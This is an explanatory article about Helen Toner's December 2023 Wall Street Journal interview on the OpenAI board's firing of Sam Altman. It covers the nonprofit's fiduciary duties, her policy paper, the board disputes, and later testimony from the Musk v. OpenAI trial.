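# Helen Toner's December 2023 Wall Street Journal interview after leaving OpenAI's board

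## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff revolted, and four days later the board agreed to take him back. Helen Toner, an Australian researcher on AI policy, was one of the four directors who had voted to fire him, and she left the board as part of the settlement. In early December she gave her first substantial public account of the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview headlined "The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side". She defended the firing by citing the duties of OpenAI's directors, which were unusual because the board governed a charity that controlled a fast-growing company.

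### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI loosely means an AI system that can do most tasks at least as well as people. OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

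Two passages in the Charter bear on what happened later. One reads, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is the legal obligation of directors to act with care and loyalty towards the organisation they govern, and in a nonprofit it includes fidelity to the organisation's purpose. In the other, OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps somebody else build safe and beneficial AGI. It also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close first, and to help that rival instead. The Charter therefore allows for the possibility that the mission succeeds without OpenAI building AGI first.

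OpenAI added the company later, to raise money. In March 2019 it announced that it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much while still serving its mission (OpenAI, 2019). It therefore created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and everything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. For first-round investors the limit was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $1 million could take out at most $100 million.

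The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

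Altman described the arrangement to Congress in June 2023, five months before the firing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) told senators that each director must perform their fiduciary duties to further the mission, and that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Toner, who voted to fire him, later read the directors' duty the same way. In his testimony, Altman did not address the harder question of what this principle required of a director once the company looked likely to fall apart.

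Outside investors had little formal say. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI by November 2023 but had no seat on the board. The directors "can essentially take decisions unilaterally", the law and business specialist Karen Brenner told Fortune (2023). However, OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers and on some 770 employees who were free to leave, and the board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive did not give it control over Microsoft or the employees.

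Toner's arguments in 2023 concerned a structure that OpenAI has since changed. OpenAI announced the new arrangement on 28 October 2025 and describes it in *Our structure*. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of all its stakeholders. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them. Shareholders now hold ordinary stock with no fixed cap on returns. When the change took effect, the Foundation owned 26% of the stock and Microsoft owned roughly 27%.

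### Toner and the other directors

Toner was 31 when the firing made her widely known. She graduated in chemical engineering from the University of Melbourne in 2014, then worked as a research analyst at organizations including Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then spent nine months in Beijing studying the Chinese AI industry. In 2019 she helped set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, and she was its director of strategy at the time of the firing. She became its interim head on 2 September 2025 (CSET, 2025) and is now its executive director, according to her CSET staff page.

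Toner joined OpenAI's board on 8 September 2021. She replaced Holden Karnofsky, who had been her manager at Open Philanthropy and whose wife co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. In the announcement by OpenAI (2021), Altman praised her understanding of AI around the world "with an emphasis on safety, which is critical for our efforts and mission".

Some of the reaction to the firing focused on Toner's earlier ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Some take high-paying jobs so they can give away what they earn, and many have come to regard advanced AI as a serious danger to humanity. Open Philanthropy made its grants on the movement's principles, and Toner had been an active member of the movement. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote during the crisis that the directors' "religion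 of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the benefits of AI for the world. By then, Toner had begun to distance herself from the movement. She told the Journal that both she and the movement had changed a good deal since 2014. Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* reproduces the Journal article in full.

Khosla's explanation applies to at most two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman. The Journal's reporters connected Toner and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, with the movement. The other two were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, held the remaining two seats. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were the only directors from outside the company, and they were one short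 of a majority on the six-member board, so they could not have removed Altman without Sutskever.

### From the firing to the interview

According to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023), one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman on the evening of Thursday 16 November to ask him to join a video call the next day. OpenAI reportedly approached Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, about the CEO role that Thursday.

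The board announced Altman's firing on Friday 17 November. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), the directors wrote that they had concluded after "a deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They wrote that this had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities and that it no longer had confidence in him. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and was to stay on as an employee, but he quit late that evening. Microsoft learned of the firing about a minute before the public did.

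The directors gave no example of what Altman had misstated or withheld. Many people guessed that the board was alarmed by the speed of OpenAI's research, but two people on opposite sides of the dispute contradicted this. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo on 18 November that the firing had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. When Toner resigned, she wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Neither was a disinterested witness, since Lightcap was trying to steady the company and Toner was answering her critics.

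In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, which Microsoft dates to 19 November, Nadella (2023) announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new AI research team. He also said he looked forward to working with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, whom the board had just chosen to replace Murati as interim chief executive. Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI staff who wanted to follow Altman now had somewhere to go.

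On Monday 20 November employees circulated an open letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Counts of the signatures rose through the day. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), had a copy with the names of a majority of the 770 employees, though it could not confirm that all the signatories worked at OpenAI. Good Morning America (2023) later reported that nearly all of about 800 employees had signed. Sutskever changed sides the same day, which ended the majority that had removed Altman. He publicly regretted his part in the firing and wrote that he "never intended to harm OpenAI".

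Just after 10 p.m. on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal in principle for Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat. Altman and Taylor confirmed the terms in messages to staff on 29 November. Microsoft would get a non-voting board observer, and the new directors would oversee an independent review of what had happened. Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for "investing a huge amount of effort in this process" and told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

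Toner announced her resignation that evening, US time, in posts on X. Toner (2023) said the decision to fire Altman was "about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", which she called the directors' role and responsibility. McCauley and Sutskever also left the board.

The Journal's interview followed about a week later; Fortune (2023) was reporting on it by 7 December. Toner did not explain in detail why she and the others had voted as they did, and she would not answer questions about her dealings with Altman. Much of what the article adds on those dealings, including a quarrel over a research paper she had co-written that October, comes from unnamed people "familiar with the matter". She said more about the negotiations after the firing, particularly her remark to a room of executives that the company's collapse could be consistent with the mission. She may have been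 reticent partly because the review had not begun in earnest. Taylor did not name WilmerHale, the law firm that would conduct it, until 8 December.

### The evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Toner gave a much fuller account on a podcast in May 2024, but for a long time the public had only the competing statements of the people involved and what reporters learned from unnamed sources. Sworn testimony came later, through a lawsuit over a different matter. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024 and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it towards profit without his knowledge. In 2025 lawyers in the case took depositions, which are interviews under oath before a trial, and some of that testimony dealt with the firing. More became public at the trial, which began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 (Associated Press,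 2026). Unlike podcast guests and newspaper sources, witnesses under oath risk prosecution for perjury if they knowingly lie about something material. They can still misremember events or describe them in a self-serving way.

OpenAI won Elon Musk's lawsuit against it on 18 May 2026. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted their finding and dismissed the claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because Musk's deadline to sue depended on a question of fact (Fortune, 2026).

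The legal ground was the statute of limitations, which in this case set a three-year deadline for bringing a claim. Musk had claimed that OpenAI and its co-founders had breached the nonprofit's charitable trust, the obligation to use its assets for its stated purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors found that he had brought both claims too late. They therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach or whether, as OpenAI argued in its defence, Musk had behaved improperly himself by trying to hire away its staff for a competing business.

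The jurors also did not decide whether Altman had been honest with his board. Their verdict was about when Musk sued, and it would have been the same whether the directors were right or badly wrong about Altman in November 2023, so it doesn't vindicate Altman or count against Toner. The testimony is the useful part of the case for the dispute between Altman and Toner, but no court has weighed it on the question of Altman's honesty.

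## The October 2023 research paper and the dispute over it

Toner's quarrel with Altman began over a policy paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. She co-wrote *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) as part of her job at the think tank CSET, which published it that October, a few weeks before the board fired Altman. Most of the paper is not about OpenAI.

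### Costly signals

Governments can make the same promise whether or not they intend to keep it, so the words alone tell a rival very little. The paper's answer is the costly signal, a statement or action that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. Anyone planning to break a promise has a reason not to make it in that form, so observers can learn something when somebody does. Toner and her co-authors thought this mattered for AI because private companies lead much of the research, their interests may differ from those of their home countries, and governments that misread each other could enter a conflict unintentionally.

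The executive summary on CSET's website lists four kinds of costly signal:

- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience that can punish the sender for breaking it. A company might promise publicly to test its AI models. In one of the paper's illustrations, a chief executive who promises to protect customers' data and then fails to do so may face discipline from the board.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in facilities for testing AI systems.
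- Installment costs fall due in the future. An example is an agreement to keep accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back over time depending on what it does next. A developer might invest in models whose inner workings people can interpret.

Three case studies apply these ideas. One is on military AI and autonomous weapons. Another is on "democratic AI", governments' attempt to build human rights, civil liberties and privacy into the technology, and includes a warning that the United States could offend partners who do not share those principles and be accused of hypocrisy. The last is on companies that release large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, told Axios (2023) that the project was "primarily looking at government entities" and had included the companies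 as one case. He added that it was not yet clear how well their signalling worked.

### The passage on OpenAI and Anthropic

The third case study compares two companies that had tried to go beyond public statements. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document describing a model's risks and testing. Anthropic held back the release of its chatbot, Claude.

Toner and her co-authors wrote that the system card had been well received by researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks, but was less successful as a broader sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety. The company's other actions had overshadowed it, they argued, above all the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". It ran on an older model, GPT-3.5, which other OpenAI customers already used widely. Toner and her co-authors charitably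 presumed that this was why OpenAI had seen no need to publish such detailed safety testing for it.

"Decoding Intentions" is less charitable about the consequences of ChatGPT's release. It says ChatGPT's success created a "sense of urgency inside major tech companies", and that competitors tried to speed up or get round their own safety and ethics reviews. Google, for example, set up a "green lane" for releasing products faster. In the paper's view, this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. The paper also lists other people's complaints about ChatGPT and GPT-4, over copyright, data labellers' working conditions, and "jailbreaks", which get round a model's safety controls.

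"Decoding Intentions" judged Anthropic much more favorably than OpenAI. Anthropic had waited to release Claude until another company put out a similarly capable product, which the paper took as a sign that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. The paper classed the delay as an installment cost, since Anthropic gave up possible future revenue and could not offset the loss later. It also said that Anthropic's motive was to promote good norms in the industry, not to win a larger market share. These judgments rest heavily on trust, because outsiders can see that a product came out late but can't easily tell how much money the delay cost or what other reasons the company had for waiting. The paper also credited Anthropic with avoiding "stoking the flames of AI hype", a phrase the Journal quoted in its article, which Kanebridge News reproduces.

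The paper does criticize OpenAI, and the comparison with a direct competitor sharpens the criticism. But the tone is mild, and the point is analytical, that a deliberate signal can get lost among actions nobody intended as signals. The passage is also short. During the crisis Willison (2023), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who called the passage "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read".

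### The attempt to remove Toner

Most accounts of the next few weeks rely on unnamed sources, but Altman put his complaint in writing, in an email to colleagues after he met Toner to discuss the paper. The New York Times saw the email and quoted it on 21 November 2023, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Altman complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's efforts on safety while praising Anthropic's approach. He said he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies. Altman was not persuaded, and wrote that "any amount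 of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

Both descriptions were accurate as far as they went. Altman was describing roughly a page of the paper and Toner was describing the rest.

Toner then emailed the other directors to alert them to the paper and offer to answer questions about it, according to one person quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). The Journal's sources said that Altman tried to convince each of the other board members he approached to fire Toner. Sutskever partly confirmed this in his deposition on 1 October 2025, testifying that he had discussed the prospect of Toner being asked to leave with at least Altman, and that "at least at one point" he had expressed support for it.

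Some of the directors later compared notes on their conversations with Altman. According to the Journal's sources, they concluded that in one conversation he had given the misleading impression that another director thought Toner should leave the board. Bloomberg's sources described several conversations and said the directors saw a pattern of manipulation in them. A source familiar with the events told The New Yorker's Charles Duhigg that Altman had set board members against each other to force Toner out, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. These reports agree on the main point, but they may not be independent. The Journal and Bloomberg both relied on people familiar with the directors' thinking, and the same few people could have spoken to all three outlets.

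Gwern thought the paper was a pretext for removing Toner. With her gone, Altman would have had a temporary majority on the board, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. The numbers fit, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the five remaining seats if they had sided together. To vote Toner off the six-member board, though, they would have needed a fourth vote, which would have made McCauley's opinion valuable. But Gwern was inferring a motive from a vote count. In his email, Altman complained about damage to the company, and Sutskever disliked the paper too, even though he wanted Altman gone.

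Several directors had concerns about Altman's honesty before the dispute over the paper, according to the Journal's sources, and one of Bloomberg's sources said that board members had begun talking about removing him earlier in the fall. The attempt to remove Toner from the board then gave the directors an incident they could check among themselves, since they had all taken part in the conversations.

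### Whether a director may publish such criticism

Altman had a reasonable case. A director owes the organisation loyalty, and readers will assume that a director who criticises it knows something they don't. One of Bloomberg's sources said he feared that regulators would take criticism from a board member as evidence of deeper problems. The passage did touch on matters close to the FTC's inquiry, such as copyright and data labelling, but it only repeated what others had said.

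Sutskever's testimony helps Altman here. He called the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and said he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He was not Altman's ally, having testified in the same deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Supporting Toner's departure would have lost him one of the votes he needed, so it is hard to see what he would have gained from it. Still, two years later he could not recall the nature of the criticism, only that the paper praised Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyer had introduced the subject by asking him about Toner's link to Anthropic through Karnofsky. The questions suggested a conflict of interest, but Sutskever did not accuse Toner of one.

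Toner's defence rests on the kind of board she sat on. OpenAI's primary duty under its Charter was to humanity, so a director who kept quiet to spare the company trouble with a regulator would arguably have put the business first. OpenAI had also chosen her for her expertise in AI policy, and an expert who compares AI companies but omits one company's faults is of little use to policymakers. Murdick pointed out that Altman had often told governments to take comfort from the board's power to fire him, and said this arrangement was itself a costly signal. That signal would be weaker if directors could not criticise the company in public.

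For a nonprofit with OpenAI's charter, Toner's argument is the better one, but she can be faulted for how she handled the paper. If Bloomberg's source has the order right, she told the rest of the board about it only after Altman had complained. She could have warned them before publication without changing the paper, which would have given Altman less to be angry about.

### Whether Altman misrepresented a colleague's view

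If Toner should not have published the passage, Altman was entitled to ask the other directors to replace her, but they could weigh the request properly only if he told them accurately where their colleagues stood. Toner later accused him of lying to them, and Fortune (2024) reported her view that the situation reached a crisis after the paper.

Bloomberg published the most specific version in December 2023. One of its sources said Altman had told some directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go". McCauley disputed that characterisation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations", but did not say what Altman recalled.

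A similar account came out at the trial, where jurors heard Toner by video in early May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Field and Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge that Altman had told Sutskever that another board member had suggested Toner resign, and that this board member said "she'd never said it". They did not name her, but McCauley was the only woman on the board apart from Toner. Toner also testified more generally about Altman's "manipulation" of board processes (The Verge, 2026).

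This evidence is less direct than it looks. Field and Lopatto seem to have been summarising Toner's testimony, and nobody has said she took part in the conversation between Altman and Sutskever. McCauley can say what she told Altman but not what he passed on. Sutskever was there, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked what he and Altman had said about Toner leaving, he said he did not remember the specifics. He also did not say when he supported her removal, so it is unclear whether he came to that view himself or was influenced by a false report of McCauley's opinion.

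According to Bloomberg's sources, Altman offered during the talks over his return to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while he was lobbying for a director's removal. The offer may count against him, because it would come close to an admission that he had misled people, and it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in the same article. The board hesitated because it thought the problems went deeper and that an apology for one incident might make that incident look like the whole reason for the firing. The Journal's sources described the offer as an apology for his behaviour towards Toner over the paper, and said that he came back without apologising. On that account, Altman could have regretted treating Toner harshly without conceding that he had misled anyone.

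Altman probably gave at least one director a wrong idea of what McCauley thought. McCauley's denial, the directors' comparison of notes and the reported apology all support this, and OpenAI offered no alternative account in its reply. It is harder to say whether he did it on purpose. He may have invented the remark, stretched a passing comment of McCauley's about the paper into a call for Toner to go, or misunderstood her. The Journal's wording, that he "left a misleading perception", is consistent with any of these.

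## The December 2023 interview and the board's duty to the mission

The Wall Street Journal article relies so heavily on unnamed sources that Kanebridge News's reprint quotes only six full sentences from the interview with Toner. Three are about the days after the firing, when an OpenAI lawyer told her that staying on the board could put her in breach of her legal duties.

### What Toner said and what she declined to say

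Toner, an AI safety researcher, told the Journal that the directors fired Altman because they had stopped trusting him, not because of safety. Their aim, she said, was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". But trust and safety were hard to separate on that board, because the outside directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what the company was doing. If they could not believe him, they could not check its safety work or anything else. In a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026, McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure needed its leaders to keep the board informed, and said "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the independent review after the crisis also attributed the firing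 to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns.

Toner declined to give the reasons for the votes or to say whether she would have done anything differently, but she said her intentions had been good.

The Journal's reporters did not explain her silence. The coming review is a likely reason, because Toner was an obvious witness and investigators could have compared what she told a newspaper with what she told them. She had also just heard a company lawyer raise a possible breach of duty, which would make most people careful. Both reasons are guesses, since Toner gave neither in the interview.

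Her reticence weakened her case. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman*, complained that she was "staying mum where it matters". Because she gave no example of dishonesty, a reader could agree that a board may dismiss a chief executive it distrusts but could not tell whether this board had good grounds.

Unnamed people told the Journal some of what Toner left out. They said that Altman's campaign against her was one of a series of actions that had eroded the directors' trust. They also said that the directors had not expected so many employees to be willing to leave, or the management team to side so firmly with Altman. Sutskever later testified that he, for one, had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

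Other outlets did not clearly separate what Toner said from what others said. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*, wrote that Toner and Altman had "frequently clashed" since 2021, but the Journal described only their dispute in October 2023. Toner told the Journal that she had rejected the lawyer's argument, but Al-Sibai took her to be suggesting that he had forced her to resign. Toner left later, as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

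### The dispute over fiduciary duty

Toner recalled that the lawyer argued the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart, so "it would be illegal for us not to resign immediately". She took this as an "intimidation tactic".

In the reporters' own, milder summary, the lawyer said she *could* be in violation of her duties. That is a warning any director ought to want to hear, whereas telling her she *would* be in violation is a threat with much less legal basis. The Journal did not name him or print his side, so readers have only Toner's version.

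Toner's answer was that OpenAI is a very unusual organisation and its nonprofit mission "comes first". Spelled out, her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The directors serve the nonprofit, and they owe their loyalty to its purpose, which is that AGI should benefit all of humanity.
2. The company is a means to that purpose.
3. A means can fail, or the directors can give it up, without any betrayal of the purpose.
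4. The collapse of the company is therefore not in itself a breach of the directors' duty.

The first premise rests on OpenAI's articles of incorporation, the legal document that founded the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to oppose a later plan to weaken the nonprofit's control, cites the articles and makes the distinction Toner's argument needs: "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission". The terms investors accepted in 2019 support the second premise, and the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival supports the third.

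However, this shows only that a collapse is not automatically a breach of duty. The directors still have to answer for how it came about. The trustees of a medical charity, for example, may close its hospital for a good reason, but they may not lose it through carelessness.

A bigger problem with the lawyer's position was that if directors had to resign whenever the staff threatened to leave, the employees and any company rich enough to hire them would hold the real power over the nonprofit.

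### "That would actually be consistent with the mission"

Toner made her best-known remark during the same negotiations. According to the Journal, a lawyer for OpenAI said that firing Altman could lead to the company's collapse, and she replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." The reply startled some of the executives. Toner did not dispute the quotation. She said she had been responding to the lawyer's intimidation, and had meant that the mission does not, by definition, require OpenAI to continue to exist. She added that in this case "we all worked very hard to ensure the company could continue succeeding".

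Taken literally, the remark and the explanation agree, since "consistent with" means only that one thing does not rule out the other. But her listeners were facing the end of their company and hundreds of jobs, and could understandably have heard the remark as approval. Some people online decided that she wanted OpenAI to die. Robison's article made the remark sound stronger by putting the words "align with the mission" in quotation marks. The Journal had not used that phrase, which suggests that the company's end would serve the mission.

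Sutskever gave a somewhat different account in his October 2025 deposition. He recalled the executive team telling the board at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He did not mention a lawyer. In his account, Toner answered that it would be consistent, and he thought she had said so "even more directly than that". The executives pushing for the board to resign that weekend included Murati, Lightcap and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to Fortune (2023).

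The two accounts could describe the same exchange, with a lawyer and several executives all making the point. They differ on what provoked her. If Sutskever is right, the executives brought up the mission themselves and Toner was contradicting them. That makes her remark less gratuitous, but it weakens her explanation that she was reacting to legal intimidation. Sutskever was recalling a conversation almost two years old, still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he had voted with Toner to fire Altman, and much of his testimony was damaging to Altman, so it is hard to dismiss him as a company witness.

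OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had agreed with Toner. He said that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, but that "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me".

He was probably right, because of Microsoft. Nadella testified at the trial that he had wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other", as Field and Lopatto reported. If OpenAI had collapsed that week, many of its researchers would probably have continued much the same work at Microsoft, which has no charitable mission above its shareholders, and the nonprofit would have lost its control over them. That outcome is much harder to defend than a collapse that ended dangerous research, which might arguably have served humanity, and Toner did not try to defend it in the interview.

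### The merger talks with Anthropic

Soon after the firing, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which might have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. According to The Information, Amodei and his sister Daniela had left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020 over differences about how to run an AI company, given the technology's pace and risks.

The talks became public within days. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, reported that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman, and that the idea "didn't get very far". Two people briefed on the matter said Amodei had declined both the job and the merger, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023).

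Sutskever testified under oath that the proposal came on Saturday 18 or Sunday 19 November and that he heard about it from Toner on a board call. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The board then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the discussions ended very soon after they began. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner seemed the most supportive.

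Toner denied parts of this on X after the deposition came out. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes her post, in which she wrote that she "wasn't the one who made" the call with Anthropic happen. She also disagreed that directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger. Only the second point really contradicts Sutskever, who had said he didn't know who made the approach. In her own deposition testimony, which jurors heard in May 2026, she called the idea "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever, who disliked the idea, may have mistaken the others' willingness to consider it for support.

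Whichever account is more accurate, the directors were willing to discuss handing OpenAI to a competitor, so the board's conduct supported Toner's claim that the mission did not depend on the company's survival. The Charter promises to help a rival that is close to AGI, which did not strictly cover this case, but the reasoning is similar. The talks also count against the idea that the directors were content to let the company collapse, since a merger could have kept the researchers together under a chief executive the board trusted.

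Anthropic was an awkward partner for Toner because of her paper and her link to the company through Karnofsky. This does not show that she was acting in Anthropic's interest, but a more experienced board might have left the first call to someone else, or made sure it could show that someone else had made it.

### What nonprofit law asks of directors

Toner invoked fidelity to the mission, which is known in nonprofit law as the duty of obedience. Fast Company Middle East and the lawyer Mark Franco of Rimon (2026) both list it among directors' main duties, along with the duty of care, which concerns how directors reach their decisions.

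Toner's position on the mission is well supported. Directors owe a fiduciary duty to a charity's mission even when its purpose seems amorphous, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024). Ann Skeet, a specialist in leadership ethics, wrote in Fortune (2023) ten days after the firing that nonprofit directors "have cause to act" if they feel the chief executive is not fulfilling the mission.

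David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the Musk jury much the same. He testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important tasks, and that directors may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. He also said that a board could not accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 from the case so far. His opinions about OpenAI were hypothetical, because they assumed facts that Musk's lawyer still had to prove. His general description of the duties is more useful, since it matches what lawyers outside the case had written. On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer focused on Schizer's lack of knowledge about AI and the value of the nonprofit's stake in the company, about $200 billion.

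Tax law also favours a board that can overrule the business it oversees. According to a legal analysis in ProMarket, the Internal Revenue Service expects a charity's independent directors to have the final say over a business like OpenAI's. The analysis treats Altman's removal over Microsoft's objection as the clearest evidence that the structure was legally proper. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the nonprofit-law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz worried about the for-profit companies putting their own interests above the charity's purpose. By that standard, a board that gave way whenever someone predicted the company's collapse would have protected the charity less well than one that held out.

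The nonprofit kept its power over the company's directors in the 2025 restructuring, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker. But many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, where, Aprill warned, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The duty of care is harder for Toner. Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, holds nonprofit directors to standards that its courts developed for business corporations, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), which cites the 1991 case Oberly v. Kirby. Under those standards, courts generally leave a decision alone if the directors acted in good faith, had no conflicting interest and informed themselves properly first. The last condition is the difficult one here. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog,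 a charity's decisions about its subsidiaries must also "thoughtfully and formally" reflect how they support its charitable purposes. A director can therefore be faithful to the mission and still fall short of the duty of care by not preparing enough before a decision.

### A rushed and inexperienced board

The directors had publicly called their review "deliberative". Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

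Ilya Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo making the case against Altman at the request of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He named people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had talked to them, and he had not checked Murati's stories with several of the people in them. When asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

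Toner testified that the board did not give Altman or Brockman a chance to tell their side before it acted and did not pull their personnel files, according to Field and Lopatto. It also took no advice from Microsoft, other investors or customers. Even Murati, whose screenshots had helped build the case, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge's live coverage of the trial. She had wanted Altman back because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

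The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". After the attempt to remove Toner, that belief was not paranoid. It justifies keeping the discussions from Altman while the directors gathered evidence, but it does not explain why they could not question him once they had it, or why they were so badly prepared for the reaction of the staff and Microsoft. Nadella said "Surprises are bad" in a Bloomberg interview that Fortune quoted on the Monday after the firing, and by then he was already asking for changes to OpenAI's governance.

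Some testimony at the trial blamed the board's lawyers for giving it bad advice. Specialists who spoke to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, thought poor governance was the more likely cause. The jury did not have to decide whether the board's process fell below the legal standard of care, and Franco's view that nonprofit boards have broad discretion over their executives suggests that such a claim would have been hard to win. Still, the board handled the dismissal poorly, and the mission does not excuse that. The decision lasted only four days, and if the mission mattered more than the company, the directors had even more reason to make sure it would hold.

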